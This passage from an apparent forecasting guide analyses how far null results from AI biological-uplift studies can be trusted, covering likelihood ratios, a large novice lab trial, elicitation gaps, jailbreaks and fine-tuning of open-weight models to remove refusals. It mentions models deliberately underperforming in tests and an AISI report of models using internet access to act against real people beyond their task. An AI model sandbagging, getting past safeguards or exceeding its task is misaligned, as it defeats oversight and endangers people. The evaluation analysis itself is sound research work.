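The observed uplift is two points in every trial. The first two trials would both yield "no significant difference", but only the second rules out an uplift of ten points. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a trial inconclusive if its interval includes both zero and the smallest effect that matters, as the first trial's does. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people. In the third trial, the difference is significant but too small to reach the ten-point margin, so forecasting questions about "any uplift" and "uplift of at least ten points" would deserve different answers.

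Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to adopt equivalence tests for this reason. They also want researchers to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that raises a safety concern, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They think existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used methods too different to compare.

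A fivefold improvement, their example of an effect worth detecting, is a poor margin for some tests. If scores in Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial stopped at 100%, no model could have multiplied the control group's 25% by five, and a large enough trial would have "excluded" a fivefold gain however much the model helped. If the control group almost never succeeds, a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to four would stay under the margin but quadruple the number of successful attacks. So before trusting an exclusion, it's worth checking how many more successful attempts the margin would allow.

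### How far should a clean result move a forecast?

The likelihood ratio is the standard tool for working out how much a result should change a forecaster's opinion. It is the probability of that result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of that result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

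In July 2026 Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out these ratios for safety benchmarks. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, compared a model that gives harmful answers at some rate p with a model that gives them half as often. A clean result on n prompts then has a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the ratio is about 0.07 if p is 1% and 0.77 if p is 0.1%. The table converts Kaur's figures into probabilities for a forecaster who initially gives the higher harm rate a 50% probability.

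| Harm rates compared | After no harmful answers in 520 | After one harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, a harmful answer has made the forecaster less worried because a model with a harm rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one suggests that the rate is lower. In the other rows, harmful answers are so rare that finding none is unsurprising. Kaur calculates that, for a test of this size, finding one harmful answer and finding none are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13%, or one in 750. Finding one is stronger evidence below that rate, and finding none is stronger above it. The rate at which they are equal is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a test ten times as large would move it to about 0.013%.

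Kaur's table compares two harm rates that are both above zero, so it doesn't contradict the idea that one demonstration beats any number of null results. If the alternative to a 1% rate is a model that can never give a harmful answer, the clean result becomes much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.99⁵²⁰, or about 0.005. A single harmful answer would then settle the question unless the scoring was wrong. One case is therefore much stronger evidence about whether something can happen at all than about how often it happens.

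Kaur's figures also assume that the prompts are independent. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If 520 independent prompts all give null results, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%. But if the prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction counts them as only about 153 independent prompts, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

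### Would the test have found it?

Many failed attempts rule out little if they were all poor ones. When no patient in a drug trial has a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the trial checked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Mayo (2025), a philosopher of science, argues more generally that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed it if it were false.

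Kaur quantifies the same idea. Let q be the chance that a test finds the capability in a model that has it, and f the chance that it reports the capability in a model that doesn't. The likelihood ratio of one null result is (1 − q)/(1 − f). If q is 90% and f is 10%, that is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. One null result from such a test is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful answer, on a benchmark where the two models give harmful answers 0.1% and 0.05% of the time.

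A high success rate alone doesn't make a null result informative. If q is 90% but f is 85%, the ratio is only 0.67, because the test flags nearly all models, whether or not they help attackers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published such rates for a real test of uplift.

To estimate q, the detection rate, testers need to run the same test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and count how often they find it. Kaur notes that AI companies often build such models but almost never report the detection rate, without which nobody can weigh a null result properly. Even with a good control, if testers find the capability in nine runs out of ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 61%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With no false alarms, a null result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.39 instead of 0.1. The control also has to resemble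 the model under test. If the model under test recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, while the control doesn't, the measured rate will be too high.

Refusals can also produce a misleading null result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) compared several versions of OpenAI's newest flagship model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the outer layer of safeguards rarely refused requests about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused them all. Forecasters can learn about the model's safeguards from those refusals, but little about what it could do without them.

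The upper bound also depends on what testers count as one attempt. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has made one attempt. The prompts aren't independent, because a wrong idea at the start may spoil all of them. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one attempt, and a second campaign has to start with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over. If the hundred failed prompts were counted separately, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate, but a single failed campaign can't rule out rates up to 95%.

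That bound ignores any positive control, so it understates what a skilled campaign can show. If two campaigns each have a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and both find nothing, the ratio is about 0.012, which would lower a forecaster's probability from 50% to just over 1%. But that calculation assumes the two testers fail for unrelated reasons. If they learned the same methods from the same colleagues, they will probably miss the same things.

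### The claim that no test can exclude

Kaur considers whether a model can produce a harmful output "under any elicitation procedure", where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. She writes that a null result on this question has a likelihood ratio of about 1 however many trials there are, because a capable model is nearly as likely to produce a null result as an incapable one. If she is right, null results are nearly useless for the broadest questions about uplift.

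This is true only if the test would usually miss the capability. If a capable model had a 0.01% chance of success on each prompt, it would fail all 520 prompts 95% of the time, and Kaur is right that the result means little. With a 1% chance, it would fail them all only 0.5% of the time. If a campaign finds the capability 90% of the time and has no false alarms, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1. As long as a capable model has a fixed chance above zero of succeeding on each attempt, enough independent failures will bring the ratio arbitrarily close to zero. Kaur's own analysis of skilled campaigns therefore contradicts the general claim.

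But some capabilities may be out of reach of the testers' methods. Suppose that, if the model has the capability, there is a 30% chance that none of those methods could ever bring it out. However many trials the testers run, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.3, so a forecaster who started at 20% could get down to only 7%. If that chance is 90%, the forecaster can't get below 18%, and Kaur's claim is close to the truth. If it is 2%, enough null results would take the forecaster down to 0.5%. Better methods lower this floor, and so does access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards.

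*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) explains mathematically why such a limit exists. Testers can reliably estimate a model's average performance on a given mix of tasks from a random sample, without knowing how the model works. That estimate doesn't guarantee anything about a different mix, which is a serious gap when attackers choose what to ask. A claim about every possible input is harder to establish, because a model can behave perfectly on everything the testers try and differently on a few inputs they don't. Unless testers know something about the model's structure that links its behaviour across inputs, the number of queries they need grows roughly as the number of possible inputs divided by the number of exceptions. For 50-bit inputs, about six characters of text, finding one of a thousand exceptions would take on the order of a trillion queries.

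A finite set of null results can rule out a bounded claim, such as "at least 10% of novices like these would succeed at this task, with this model and this much time", but it can never rule out the claim that some user, with some method, would get help. A question writer who wants a null result to count as NO has to ask about a bounded claim.

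## What did the largest laboratory trial rule out?

One large trial has tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt techniques used in making viruses. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported no significant difference between the groups in how many people finished the main tasks. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and mostly very small or short.

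### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught participants safety but nothing about the tasks. Participants were given a goal for each task, then had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

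The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, they registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three.

The model group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4 at the start and GPT-5 from August. These models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so classifiers can't explain the result. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the other group. Four people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusion.

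The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from. After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. They did this before finding out who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with anything from the models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half. Nobody can tell from this result alone whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference.

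The result is much more informative in percentage points. The estimate is a loss of 1.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 9.9 to a gain of 6.9. The trial would therefore count as an exclusion if the exclusion margin were ten points.

The two upper limits are consistent, even though multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 gives 17%, a gain of more than ten points. The ratio could be that high only if the group without models was lucky to get five successes, meaning its true rate was below 6.6%. For example, true rates of 3.5% without models and 9% with them would give a ratio of about 2.6 and a gain of less than six points.

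Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.15. The results rule out a gain of that many points but not a ratio that high. So the answer to "Do these models raise novices' success rate by at least 20 percentage points?" is clearly no, but the trial doesn't settle "Do they at least double it?"

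So few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large relative effect. Five people succeeded without models, so 13 would have had to succeed with them for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The nine successes are still some evidence against effects of that size. If the models had doubled the odds of success, about six of the nine would have come from the model group on average, but only four did. That split is 0.42 times as likely under a doubling as under no effect. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. For a tripling, the ratio is 0.16 and the probability falls from 50% to 14%.

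### Signs of help along the way

More people passed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative about where the models might have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned to compare these results, and the table adds a check against a ten-point margin.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) | Ten-point gain excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1 (−10 to 7) | Yes |
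| Measuring out liquid | 82% | 78% | 4 (−9 to 17) | No |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | 14 (−2 to 28) | No |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −3 (−15 to 9) | Yes, narrowly |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6 (−5 to 18) | No |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 4 (−6 to 13) | No |

None of these differences is significant, but the cell-culture result comes close (P = 0.059, against a cut-off of 0.05) and is compatible with a gain of 28 points. Among the 128 people who attended enough sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, which is a significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned this comparison as a supporting analysis. It deserves some caution, because leaving people out after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, and testing several tasks makes a chance finding more likely. Still, the models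 probably did help people to grow cells, since the model group also succeeded about six days sooner and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

The researchers had also registered an intermediate milestone, short of full success, for each task. The model group reached it more often in every core or later task except virus production, where the rates were almost identical, but again no difference was significant. An exploratory analysis split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues also estimated the probability that models helped people get further in each of the tasks, and the estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

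The researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model only after seeing how few people had finished. The model estimates each task's effect partly from the others and allows for some participants being more able than others. For a "typical" task of this kind, it gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The same analysis puts the probability of any improvement at 85.5%.

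The upper limit of 2.62 also appears in the main result by coincidence. The combined analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's public summary uses this interval for the effect on an average novice, rounding the upper limit to 2.4 times.

A ratio for a typical task is hard to apply to an attack. In the internet-only group, 55% kept their cells alive, so no model could have multiplied that rate by more than about 1.8. Gains can also compound across tasks. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by nearly 2.9. That didn't happen in this trial, where the model group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, but the possibility is a reason not to treat 1.42 as a limit on uplift over a whole project.

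### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many people attributed the result to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. On this view, a model can describe how to handle cells, but a novice still has to learn to do it. Some of the participants' experience fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Participants who had models also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

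In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND tested this explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before assembling anything by hand. That choice takes no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help with it.

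Many participants in the model arm requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted them as requesting the right materials, which put the total at 56 of the 60 who requested any. Because only 12 people went on to succeed, most seemed to have had a good plan that they couldn't carry out. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted, going by what each person used in their last attempt.

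| Model group in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Twenty-nine people therefore had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Under the original coding, the success rate was 12 out of 56 (21%). If all 60 had used a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people in the model group would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group.

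This is probably too optimistic. People who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed at the next stage anyway. Seventeen people had a workable plan and still failed, so a lack of manual skill or time remained a serious barrier. Researchers would need the same recount for the internet-only group to find out whether planning was better or worse with the models than with the internet alone. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that measure has the flaw the reanalysis uncovered.

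The pattern across tasks also counts against manual skill as the whole explanation. The models seem to have helped most with growing cells, which depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If manual skill had been the main obstacle, they should have helped least with that task. They did worst at assembling DNA, the task with the most analysis on paper, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

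Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from SecureBio's laboratory experience that people use "tacit knowledge" to mean two different skills without separating them. They think a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years of practice. The cell-culture result supports the claim about manual techniques, since 55% of people without models or a teacher succeeded within eight weeks. But much of their evidence concerns students, who usually have someone to correct them. Also, fewer than one in five people in either group produced the virus.

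Bad advice therefore seems to have been a large part of the problem in the DNA task, alongside limited skill. This matters to a forecaster because newer models can give better advice, but a new release doesn't improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind the failures and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This evidence is only about the advice, and a trial is still needed to measure how many more novices would succeed by following it.

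### No repeat with newer models yet

As of early December 2026, no repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published, although Active Site plans to run one. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, pointed out in a post for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti would like a similar trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests companies use between trials are still reliable.

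Discussions of laboratory uplift still rely heavily on the 2025 result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, uses it to suggest that models help novices much more with digital than physical work. For digital work, it cites Zhang and colleagues, whose novices were about three and a half times as accurate with models, compared with a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. The gap is large, but the two studies used different tasks and models.

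The AI company Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. For its Beam model, it has published only a small exercise on paper. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The company cites the small sample and an outlier, then concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. An exercise this small can't support that conclusion, especially without a comparison group that used only the internet.

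### What forecasters can take from the trial

All the exclusions below apply to novices like these, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. At the usual 95% confidence level, the trial excludes these claims:

- Models raise the share of novices who complete the core tasks by ten percentage points or more.
- At least one in five novices with models can complete the core tasks. The upper limit for the model group is about 13%.

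It makes these claims less likely:

- Models double or triple a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. A tripling lies just outside the interval for the risk ratio, but with nine finishers that is too close to call it excluded.
- A model that beats experts on biology questions will give novices an equally large advantage in the laboratory.
- Models are no help at all in the laboratory. The cell-culture result and the progress through intermediate steps both count against this, though not conclusively.

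It leaves these claims untouched:

- Models help trained biologists or teams of experts. Righetti expects trials of expert uplift to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.
- Novices with models pull ahead over a longer period. The model group got further through the steps, and nobody knows how many more would have finished with another two months.
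- Later models give more uplift, either because their advice is better or because people have learned to use them well.
- Models help with the parts of a project that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one procedure.
- Some unusually able novice gets decisive help. An average over 77 people can hide a large effect on one of them.

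## Why can better elicitation or a later jailbreak overturn a null result?

A test of uplift covers one version of a model, with the safeguards and tools it had at the time, used by people with a particular level of skill who put in limited effort. A later test under different conditions can find uplift without either test being wrong.

New versions matter most for questions about AI in general. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built for hacking tests. Once a newer model passes a test like that, older models' failures still hold for those models but are no longer a reason to think that no model can pass. If a question names one model, the release of a different model can't change the answer, but an update to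 the named model or a change in any of the other conditions can.

### Two null results from 2024

Two early studies of biological risk found no significant uplift under different conditions. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND experiment, in which teams planned an attack. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), people worked alone on written research tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat.

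| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Two LLMs from summer 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Safeguards | In place | Refusals removed for experts, in place for students |
| Model's tools | Chat only | Chat only |
| Users | 12 main teams of three, most with some biology and LLM experience | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students |
| Effort | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
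| Change with a model | −0.22 on a 9-point scale (P = 0.64) | +0.88 for experts and +0.25 for students on a 10-point scale, neither significant |

One of the two LLMs in the RAND experiment refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. Mouton and colleagues thought this probably explained why those teams scored about the same as the teams without a model. For that LLM, the null result mostly reflects its safeguards. But refusals can't explain the whole result. The other LLM was more willing to talk about attacks, and its teams scored slightly lower still, perhaps because they lost time checking its answers.

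OpenAI's experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and they gained more than the students, who had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. The missing refusals may explain the difference, but the experts also knew more biology and asked more detailed questions, and only about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to both groups. The null result was also close. OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome measured, because no correction for testing several outcomes would have been needed.

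Better elicitation might have changed either result, but the only direct attempt in these studies is weak evidence that it would. After seeing the RAND teams struggle, the researchers added a team of people skilled at jailbreaking. Its plan got the highest score of the 15, 5.24. Judging from the chat logs, the team seems to have done well because it read scientific papers carefully. The graders also didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step in which they had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

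RAND published a much more pessimistic assessment in December 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments had relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and might be creating a false sense of security. They questioned three 2024 models and reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

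This is good evidence against applying the 2023 result to later models, at least on what a model can explain, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves, so they showed what informed users could get out of the models. They did not show how much further a novice would get with a model than with the internet alone. The Active Site trial made that comparison with newer models and found no significant difference in how many novices finished the core tasks.

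### How much do tests leave out?

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better effort could draw out. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the gains from better methods on a common scale. Suppose a new technique improves the score of a model trained with an amount of computing C. If reaching the same score by training alone would have taken a larger amount C′, the technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

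For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those tasks was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and teaching a model to use one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were limited to one kind of task.

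Those figures are from 2023, when models often came without tools that are now standard, so the same techniques would probably add less today. AISI found some evidence of this in software engineering. In late 2024 the best supporting software raised models' success rate by almost 40% over a basic set-up, but by late 2025 the difference seemed to be shrinking. AISI couldn't tell whether the software had become less useful or its developers hadn't yet adapted it to the newest models.

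The gap remained, though. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools for one leading model, and its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The new set-up also reached a 25% success rate while processing about 13% as much text as the old one, so an attacker paying by the word could get that success rate for roughly an eighth of the price.

A gap like this limits what a larger sample can show. If thirty out of thirty independent attempts fail, the testers can exclude success rates above 9.5%, but only for the methods they used. If better methods could add up to ten percentage points, the upper bound for an attacker is 19.5%. With 3,000 failures in 3,000 attempts, the bound for the testers' methods falls to 0.1%, but the bound for an attacker falls only to 10.1%. The testers would then learn more from spending two weeks on better methods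 than from running another thousand attempts.

Users can also get less help from a model than it is able to give. METR points out that 40% of the participants in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Third-party software for getting more out of a new model may also take months to appear. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed, but that doesn't prove the extra use helped, since keener people might both ask more questions and work harder. Newer models handle badly written questions better, which may narrow the gap between what a model can do and what users get from it.

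Extra time doesn't always help. Only two of the 100 participants in OpenAI's study failed to finish within five hours, so a longer session might have changed little unless the tasks were also harder.

Testers also sometimes have good reasons to withhold tools that an attacker would have. OpenAI turned off web browsing in its 2024 study for security reasons. By June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues had found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that models could take the first steps in operating specialised biology software, so a test with no tools now leaves out more than it used to. In hacking tests, AISI had given models internet access to match what attackers have. In August 2026 it reported that models had used this access to act against real people, well beyond their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*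 (2026), it paused its riskiest tests and tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. A model's failure under these controls is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do without them.

A model that deliberately underperforms in tests would widen the gap, although by December 2025 researchers had seen this only in models they had told or trained to underperform.

### What does a refusal show?

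A model can score poorly on a test because it refuses to answer, even when it could answer many of the questions correctly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave a set of written questions about biological threats to gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, which included rewarding it for complying, the model scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

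Safeguards, like weak elicitation, can keep a test from showing all that a model can do, and a jailbreak can suddenly remove that barrier. By December 2025 AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests for every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some models had become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two systems released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the later one. AISI expected a novice to take far longer. A null result from novices using a well-defended model may therefore hold for some time, provided nobody publishes a way past its safeguards. The 10-minute jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, and a novice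 might have found it too.

The improvement was also uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. How hard a model was to jailbreak depended on how much work the company had put into its defences, and more capable models weren't noticeably harder to jailbreak. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new or powerful model's safeguards will hold.

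Testers can remove most of this uncertainty by testing a version without safeguards. A jailbreak can give an attacker little more than that version, so a null result there should hold despite later jailbreaks, leaving only the elicitation gap. The Active Site trial removed some of the safeguards by leaving out the safety classifiers, so its result will still stand if somebody bypasses them.

Safeguards can also improve. If a company fixes the weakness that let a model help an attacker, the answer to "Does the model help attackers today?" may change from yes back to no, but the answer to "Has anyone shown that it helps?" stays yes.

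### Closed models and open weights

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can block a new jailbreak, ban a user or withdraw the model. After a withdrawal, outsiders can no longer use the model to show that it helps attackers, though an earlier case of help might still come to light. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The developer can't recall or repair the downloaded copies, and AISI says that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals.

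Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance that somebody finds a method that gets real help from a particular model. If the developer withdraws the model after six months, the chance that anyone finds such a method in time is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17

At 3% a month, the chance over three years with open weights is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. The monthly chance wouldn't stay constant. It might fall as people lose interest in an old model, or rise as they build better software to use with it. But even a small monthly chance adds up, so after a null result for an open-weight model, a forecaster should be less confident of NO the further away the deadline is.

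Barnett and Thiergart point out that releasing a model's weights also puts attackers on essentially the same footing as testers, since attackers can then train the model for dangerous tasks too. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect, so even a null result for a closed model depends partly on the developer's security.

For some decisions, a provisional null result is good enough if the developer can act later. METR suggests that a company could release a closed model after quick tests and tighten its safeguards if a slower trial later found a problem, as long as the risk in the meantime was tolerable. That plan doesn't work once people have downloaded the model's weights.

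Withdrawing one closed model has less effect on questions about AI as a whole, because open models are not far behind. In 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

### An attempt at an upper bound

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that testing only the released version isn't enough, because anyone can modify an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues therefore acted as attackers and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model, training the finished model further for particular tasks.

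OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best methods. For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing, search the web and find errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

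The biology version of the fine-tuned gpt-oss improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused requests and could browse the web. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same as o3 on tests from SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too.

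Hacking scores hardly changed, because the original model already answered every request, leaving no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

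They also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

This is much stronger evidence than a null result from the released model, because it covers jailbreaks and many of the improvements that an attacker might make. It still isn't a true upper bound, for several reasons:

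- **Better methods may exist.** Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and used simple supporting software. They accept that more elaborate software, or several models working together, might have done better.
- **An attacker could add knowledge.** OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biology out of the original training data, and somebody could put it back. This may not help much, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI hadn't filtered in the same way.
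- **The tests stand in for real attacks.** Most of them were harmless questions about important steps, and no novices took part, so readers have to infer uplift from the model's own scores.
- **The comparison with o3 has to be sound.** If OpenAI was wrong about o3, it may also be wrong about gpt-oss. The margin may not have been large, since in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.
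- **The attacker's budget has to stay a real limit.** AISI notes that the cost of developing a model with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly. Work that cost a million dollars in 2025 may later be within reach of many more people, who will still be able to download gpt-oss.

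## How does one-sided resolution distort forecasts?

Suppose a question asks whether anybody will demonstrate by the end of the year that a certain model gives novices real help with a biological attack. For it to resolve YES, it isn't enough that the model gives such help. Somebody has to test for the uplift, the test has to find it, the testers have to publish before the deadline, and whoever resolves the question has to accept the report. If U is the claim that the uplift is real, then

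P(YES) = P(U) × P(demonstration | U) + P(not U) × P(false positive | not U)

where the vertical bar means "given", so P(demonstration | U) is the chance of getting through all four steps if there is uplift to find.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone runs a suitable test, a 60% chance that it finds the uplift, an 80% chance that the testers publish in time and an 80% chance that the resolver accepts what they publish. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 30%. A forecaster who is 50% confident that the uplift is real should therefore forecast 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. Allowing for a 2% chance of a false positive if the uplift is not real would raise the forecast to 16%.

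The 15% is the right answer to the question as written. But a reader who sees it beside a title about AI and biological weapons will probably take it for the chance that the model helps attackers, which this forecaster puts more than three times as high. The reader can't work out that chance from the 15% without knowing how likely uplift is to be demonstrated if it exists. The same forecast could come from somebody who is certain of the uplift but expects hardly any testing, or from somebody who thinks uplift is unlikely but sure to be demonstrated if it exists.

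### What does a silent year teach?

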